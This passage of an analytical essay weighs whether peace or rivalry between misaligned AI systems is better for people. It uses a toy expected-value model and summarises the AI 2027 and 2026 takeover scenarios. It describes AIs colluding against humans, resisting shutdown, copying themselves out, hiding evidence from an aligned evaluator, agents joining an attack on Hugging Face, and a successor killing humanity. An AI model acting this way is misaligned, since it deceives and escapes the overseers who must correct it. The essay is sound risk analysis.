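Outside such tests, AI agents have also cooperated against outsiders. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged messages in July 2026, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents all came from one developer, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what rival systems would do.

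### Borrowed goals and human control

In nearly all of this work, people gave the agents their goals, such as winning a crisis, maximising profit or finishing a job. Even in the Plan B experiments, Stastny planted the flaw he then tried to change. Agents protecting other agents is a partial exception, since nobody asked them to, but this is far from a long-term goal that competes with human interests. A misaligned system might be more patient than Keppo and colleagues' sellers or more willing to compromise than Payne's leaders.

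People also wrote the rules of the games and could switch the agents off, and no agent had a realistic chance to divide up what people own. The experiments therefore can't show how such systems would treat people who could no longer stop them.

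## When less conflict helps humans and when it hurts them

Peace between misaligned AI systems would spare people a war, but they might also lose the benefits of rivalry between those systems. A simple model can compare these effects. Nobody knows the true value of any of its quantities, so it is only an illustration, but it shows which ones the answer depends on.

### Weighing rivalry against peace

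Suppose a future in which people keep a decisive say is worth 1, and one in which they lose it is worth 0. Let *r* be the chance that people keep their say if the systems stay rivals, and *c* the chance if the systems make peace. Rivalry turns into war with probability *q*. A war destroys a share *D* of the value people would otherwise have had. It also causes suffering of badness *S*, where *S* = 0.5 means the suffering is half as bad as keeping a decisive say is good.

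Rivalry is then worth

*r*(1 − *qD*) − *qS*

and peace is worth *c*. Peace is better when

*q*(*rD* + *S*) > *r* − *c*.

The left side is the expected harm from war. The right side is how much rivalry adds to people's chance of keeping their say.

| Situation | *r* | *c* | *q* | *D* | *S* | Value of rivalry | Value of peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace weakens people, war causes no vast suffering | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
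| Peace weakens people, war causes vast suffering | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| People have already lost power | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Inclusive settlement | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.40 |

In the top row, the expected harm from war is 0.06 and the benefit from rivalry is 0.15, so people do better if the systems stay rivals. That would change only if war were more than 75% likely. Adding vast suffering raises the expected harm to 0.21, which makes peace better. The answer changes when *S* passes 0.3, so two people who agree about every probability could still disagree about peace if they weight suffering differently.

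If people have already lost power, they can't benefit from rivalry among the AIs and have nothing left for a war to destroy. Peace is then better if there is any chance of war and *S* is above zero. If the war would destroy only paperclips, it makes no difference to us.

An inclusive settlement gives people at least as good a chance of keeping a say as rivalry does, so *r* − *c* is zero or negative, and peace is better whenever war does any harm. An exclusive pact might leave people no say. If it does, and *S* is zero, rivalry can't be worse than the pact, however likely war is, because a small chance of keeping a say is at least as good as none.

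The model leaves out a lot. It assigns no value to humans surviving without a decisive say, so someone who cares mainly about survival would need different numbers. It also assumes that peace causes no suffering. In the second row, peace would lose its advantage if the systems then ran projects that caused suffering of 0.06 or more.

The quantities also depend on one another. Closely matched systems may have the most reason to bid for human help, which raises *r*, but they may also be the most likely to fight a long war. A war might even help people by exhausting both systems, which would make *D* negative. The model compares permanent rivalry with permanent peace, but the systems might well be rivals for some years and then make peace. People would then care how long the rivalry lasted and what they could gain from it.

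### The treaty in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), includes a peace that leaves people out. In one of its two endings, the American company OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it because the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computers, and the authorities almost always follow its advice.

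DeepCent's system, DeepCent-2, is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same if it could. The two systems want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries hand over more of their factories and armed forces to AI. By the end of the year, the new factories make a million robots a month.

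In 2029 the United States and China agree to end the arms race, and the two AI systems propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. Its official goal is for both countries to flourish, but it actually carries out a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems, made to avoid fighting each other. People enjoy cures for most diseases and generous incomes while the robot economy spreads. In mid-2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

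The handover to Consensus-1 is designed so that neither system has to trust the other. They replace their computers in stages with ones that run the successor, and each monitors the other's progress. If one side breaks the deal when the work is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own computers that already obey the treaty, as well as all of its opponent's. Hiding a data centre is also risky, because that side's own treaty-bound computers would search for it.

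In the model's terms, *c* is zero in this story. But *r* was already close to zero when the countries signed the treaty, since Kokotajlo and colleagues put people's last plausible chance of control at about the end of 2027. Suppose *r* had been 0.05. Continued rivalry would have been slightly better for people than the treaty if there were no vast suffering. If a war would have destroyed everything and *S* were 0.1, peace would have been better if the chance of war was above one in three.

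The secret agreement of 2028 may have mattered more than the treaty. Only DeepCent-2 really understood what Agent-5 was doing, so it could have warned people in exchange for something it wanted, though they might have been too dependent on Agent-5 to act on the warning. After the agreement, the two countries still behaved as rivals, but their AI systems did not. People bore the burdens of an arms race without the protection that a real rivalry between the systems might have given them. Hostility between two governments is therefore poor evidence that their AI systems will keep each other in check.

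*AI 2027 Response* objects that this cooperation is implausible because the systems are so unequal in power and would find it hard to negotiate. Inequality alone needn't prevent a deal, since the weaker system can accept a smaller share. But if Agent-5 is pulling ahead, it may later have no reason to honour the deal. The joint successor would solve this problem, but in the story it arrives about a year after the first agreement. Until then, DeepCent-2 would depend on Agent-5 still needing it, and it might do better to warn people.

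### The settlement in the 2026 scenario

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), whose main author signs as Steven, ends in a different kind of peace. It changes two main assumptions of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists when people try to shut it down.

Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to discover its misalignment, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights, the numbers that define a trained model. At DeepCent, a misaligned system called Deep-1 studies the stolen copy and decides to cooperate with it. The two form something like a merged company, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both working throughout DeepCent. Each would turn on the other if it could seize power alone, but neither can, so they keep cooperating.

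Meanwhile, a leaked memo about Agent-4 alarms the American government, which orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a competitor's aligned system, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the clearest evidence from its records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president has Agent-4 shut down anyway, and China stops using it too, but by then Agent-4 has copied itself to computers around the world.

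Agent-4 next publishes its own weights and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start to use it, partly because they fear American dominance. It gains control of many of their weapons and helps terrorist groups make viruses. Deep-1, now improved and renamed Deep-2, gains control of much of China's military technology. Even so, the two systems estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, and the United States is using its greater computing power to push Elara-3 ahead of them.

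In December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States retaliates against Iran but, on Elara-3's advice, goes no further. The misaligned systems conclude that they probably can't start a war big enough to let them take over the world, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. They will leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

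The three systems design their own Consensus-1 to enforce the deal, along with a public arms control treaty. Their Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough suitable chips takes nearly a year. Until then, inspectors from several countries enforce the treaty by crude means. About 90% of the world's AI computing power is switched off, and workers cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. The deal holds, and people eventually settle the galaxies, but they permanently lose three-quarters of space.

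The misaligned systems estimate that fighting would get them only about 10% of the universe on average, even before counting the losses from war. They get 75% because Elara-3 wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause and prefers a smaller guaranteed share to a gamble. The other two are much more willing to gamble.

Whether the deal is good for people depends on what they value. If they want a decisive say over Earth, *c* is close to 1 and the deal is better than continued rivalry. If they care in proportion to how much of the universe they get, *c* is only 0.25. Taking the 10% estimate at face value, *r* is 0.9, and peace is better only if

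*q*(0.9*D* + *S*) > 0.65.

If war were certain but caused no vast suffering, the deal would be justified only if war would destroy more than 72% of what people valued. In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo says it is a bit too fast and too optimistic. He suggests that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a world war might have broken out. Steven also finds it plausible that the deal would collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model.

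The settlement also doesn't include everyone equally. Most governments know only about the arms treaty. China's leaders learn too late that the systems they relied on have betrayed them, and an American-led world government replaces them. People in those countries survive, but have less say in what happens than Americans do.

Both stories end with a joint successor called Consensus-1. It kills people in one story and protects them in the other, where an aligned system helps design it while people could still win a war. Whether a binding peace is good for people therefore depends on who can check its terms and who could still refuse them. Neither story is evidence that events would go this way. Steven admits that he took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and isn't sure whether he reused it for lack of imagination or because the problem requires something like it.

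### Sorting measures by what they change

Measures meant to reduce conflict affect different quantities in the model. Removing spite or making systems risk-averse can lower *q* without any agreement between the systems. Binding commitments can also lower *q*, but they may lower *c* by making it safe for the systems to do without people.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main risk for people |
|---|---|---|
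| Removing spite | Lowers *q* and *S* | Rivals may find it easier to agree on a pact |
| Surrogate goals | Lower *D* and *S* when a threat is carried out | Threats may become more common |
| Risk aversion | Lowers *q* | A system may prefer a safe pact to an uncertain human promise |
| Binding commitments and mutual verification | Lower *q* | *c* may fall |
| Concern for people | Raises *c* | People may become useful hostages |

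An AI system that cared about people might not have to give up much for them. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden points out that the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources an AI system could reach. A system that wanted the whole universe could let people live well here while losing very little, and use surveillance to stop them from competing with it. People would then survive but not have a decisive say in what happens. Finnveden suggests that treating AI systems fairly might help, because a system that had absorbed a sense of justice might treat people better in return.

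He also suggests developing AI tools that help people negotiate. These tools could quickly and cheaply look for deals among many parties with complicated interests, while people kept the right to approve the result. This might raise *c* by making it easier to include people in a settlement. It would also partly answer the argument that AI systems will make a pact simply because they can talk faster than people can. But people would have to trust their negotiator, and in *AI 2027* the systems that negotiate the treaty betray the people they negotiate for.

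### How a surrogate goal works

A surrogate goal leaves the threats between two systems in place but changes what happens when one of them carries out a threat. In the earlier hostage example, system A considers the loss of a city as bad as losing 30 units, and system B threatens to destroy it unless A hands over 10. Suppose carrying out the threat would cost B 5 units, and A gives in 80% of the time. On average, B gains

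0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 units,

and the city has a one-in-five chance of destruction.

Now A adopts a new goal that has nothing to do with people. It comes to consider a certain pointless computer simulation, such as one of clouds, as bad as losing 30 units. B can threaten to run the simulation instead. Since this is exactly as bad for A as losing the city, A gives in just as often. If running the simulation costs B only 4 units, B now gains

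0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2 units,

so B prefers the harmless threat. A still loses 10 units when it gives in. But when it refuses, the result is a simulation of clouds and the city survives.

This works only if B believes that A really has the new goal. If B suspects that A is pretending and will give in only 60% of the time, B expects to gain 4.4 units from the harmless threat and will threaten the city instead. A must also keep the goal when it modifies itself or designs a successor. And A mustn't let the goal interfere with its ordinary work, for example by spending resources to stop meteorologists from simulating clouds.

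Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that keeps the pattern of demands and concessions but replaces some harmful outcomes with less harmful ones, so that no party is worse off. One of several open questions Finnveden lists is when a surrogate goal would be credible while people still supervise the system, since they might refuse to let A give up 10 units to prevent a simulation they know is harmless. He proposes testing whether current language models can adopt surrogate goals and whether they try to keep those goals when designing other systems.

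Threats might also become more common if carrying them out does less damage. In the model's second row, suppose surrogate goals reduce *S* from 0.5 to 0.1 but raise *q* from 0.3 to 0.4. The value of rivalry would still rise from 0.19 to 0.28, exceeding the value of peace. But surrogate goals do not protect people from a war fought over power stations.

### The case for risk-averse AI systems

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such a system would prefer $40 for certain to a 50% chance of $100. The aim is to let humans make deals with misaligned systems without giving up much. A risk-neutral system, which cares only about the average amount it would get, would demand more than half the universe to give up a 50% chance of taking it all, and it might not believe such an offer.

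Forethought recommends a particular form of risk aversion, with the example

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−0.01*w*</sup>,

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars and *u* is how much it values that wealth. However rich the system becomes, *u* never exceeds 1, and $394 is already worth about 0.981. Suppose the system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and sees a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 is then enough, because 0.51 × 0.981 is slightly more than 0.5. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to about 10 cents a day.

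The system's risk aversion wouldn't need to match this target exactly. A system ten thousand times less risk-averse would accept about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which might still be much less than its work was worth. But a system that was too risk-averse might choose a nearly certain $10 from theft over working for a larger but less certain payment.

Risk aversion could have changed the bargaining in the 2026 scenario. If Agent-4 had valued wealth in this way, and had believed it had a 10% chance of taking over and that there was a 51% chance people would keep their word, about $22 would have been enough to get it to accept a deal. But the aligned system was the risk-averse one, and its caution helped its opponents get most of the universe. Risk aversion in misaligned systems makes deals cheaper for people, but it may make them more expensive when the systems bargaining for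 people are risk-averse.

Risk aversion could also reduce war between AI systems, because war is a gamble. Suppose two systems contest $100, each would win half the time, and fighting costs nothing. If both are risk-neutral, no split is better than war for both. If both are risk-averse enough to prefer a certain $40 to the gamble, they both prefer any split that gives each at least $40.

Forethought argues that risk aversion also makes it harder for rivals to hire a system away from people, because a risk-averse system cares more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If the system thinks people are 51% likely to pay and a rival is at most 50% likely to, it will take $394 from people even if the rival offers the whole universe.

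But this protection depends on people being more believable than the rival. Suppose the rival proves its intentions by letting the system inspect its code, and the system concludes that the rival is 90% likely to pay. The rival's offer of $100 is worth 0.9 × 0.63 ≈ 0.57 to the system. If the system is only 51% sure that people will pay, no offer from them can be worth more than 0.51 to it, however large the sum. A tool that helps AI systems verify one another's promises could therefore undo much of the benefit of making them risk-averse, unless people can use it too.

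The same applies to a joint takeover. Risk-averse systems should turn down a plot if it is less likely to succeed than people are to pay them, but they should join if a pact makes success nearly certain. Forethought accepts that payment won't work on extremely powerful systems that are sure they would win, and hopes that weaker systems will help people align those systems first.

Risk aversion may be easier to train than good values, because developers can calculate which gamble a system should choose and reward it accurately. Forethought suggests paying models real money to spend as they like, within safe limits. Developers could train them on gambles below $1,000 and test them on prizes of up to $100,000. According to Forethought, initial experiments with language models found that risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.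 But developers can't safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world, and a system already aiming to take over might fake its answers.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of *Risk-Averse AIs* doubted that anything like current training could make a superintelligence reliably risk-averse. Someone replied that this is uncertain, but that the chances are somewhat better with less powerful systems. In the LessWrong discussion, commenters considered whether people might learn more by catching bolder systems in the act. A defender of risk aversion replied that an attempt would have to get quite far to convince the world, and by then it might well succeed.

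### Would calmer rivals ally against people?

Measures that calm a rivalry without ending it can also be dangerous, because a system that no longer hates its rival may be more willing to join it. Removing spite makes more deals acceptable to both systems, including pacts that exclude humans as well as settlements that include them.

The model gives an estimate of how large this side effect would have to be to cancel the benefit. In its first row, cutting the chance of war from 30% to 15% raises the value of rivalry from 0.34 to 0.37. Suppose the same measure also creates a chance that the systems will make the pact, which is worth 0.25 to people. The measure still helps if that chance is below 25%. If the pact would leave people with nothing, the limit falls to about 8%, so even a fairly small increase in the risk of a pact could outweigh the benefit.

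The side effect is probably smallest for surrogate goals, which in theory leave the terms of every bargain unchanged. It may be larger for removing spite, although rivals that want different things still have reasons to betray each other. Risk aversion could strengthen or weaken the side effect, depending on whether people or the other systems make the more reliable promises. Binding commitments carry the greatest risk because they remove the fear of betrayal that makes a pact hard to keep. In the three-person duel, letting the two stronger players make a binding pact cut the weakest player's chance of survival from about 40% to 5%.

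Making war between rival AIs less likely can also weaken the case for a pact between them. In the model's second row, peace is worth 0.25 to people and rivalry 0.19. If developers first halve the chance of war, the value of rivalry rises to about 0.30, and people then do better without the pact. Work on spite and work on commitment are therefore partly substitutes, because success in the first gives people less reason to take the risks of the second.

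People also don't know whether they will still have any power when a conflict comes. Suppose they will be either in the situation in the model's first row, where they still have power, or in the one in its third, where they have lost it. A commitment tool that turns rivalry into peace leaves them 0.09 worse off in the first situation and 0.15 better off in the second, so it is worth having only if they think the chance that they will have lost power is above 37.5%. Halving the chance of war helps them in both situations, by 0.03 in the first and 0.075 in the second, as long as it doesn't push the systems into an alliance.

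Mature AI systems will probably be able to invent their own commitment tools, so human work on such tools would matter mainly in the early period. War between the systems seems most likely then, but that is also when people have the most leverage to lose.

Commitments that depend on human enforcement, like the contracts in CoopEval, are one way to ease this conflict. The inspections in the 2026 scenario are similar, because people can see for themselves that a data centre is dark or a cable is cut, and they could withdraw their help if the terms began to harm them. Steven notes that the treaty's verification measures work only because people invested in them beforehand.
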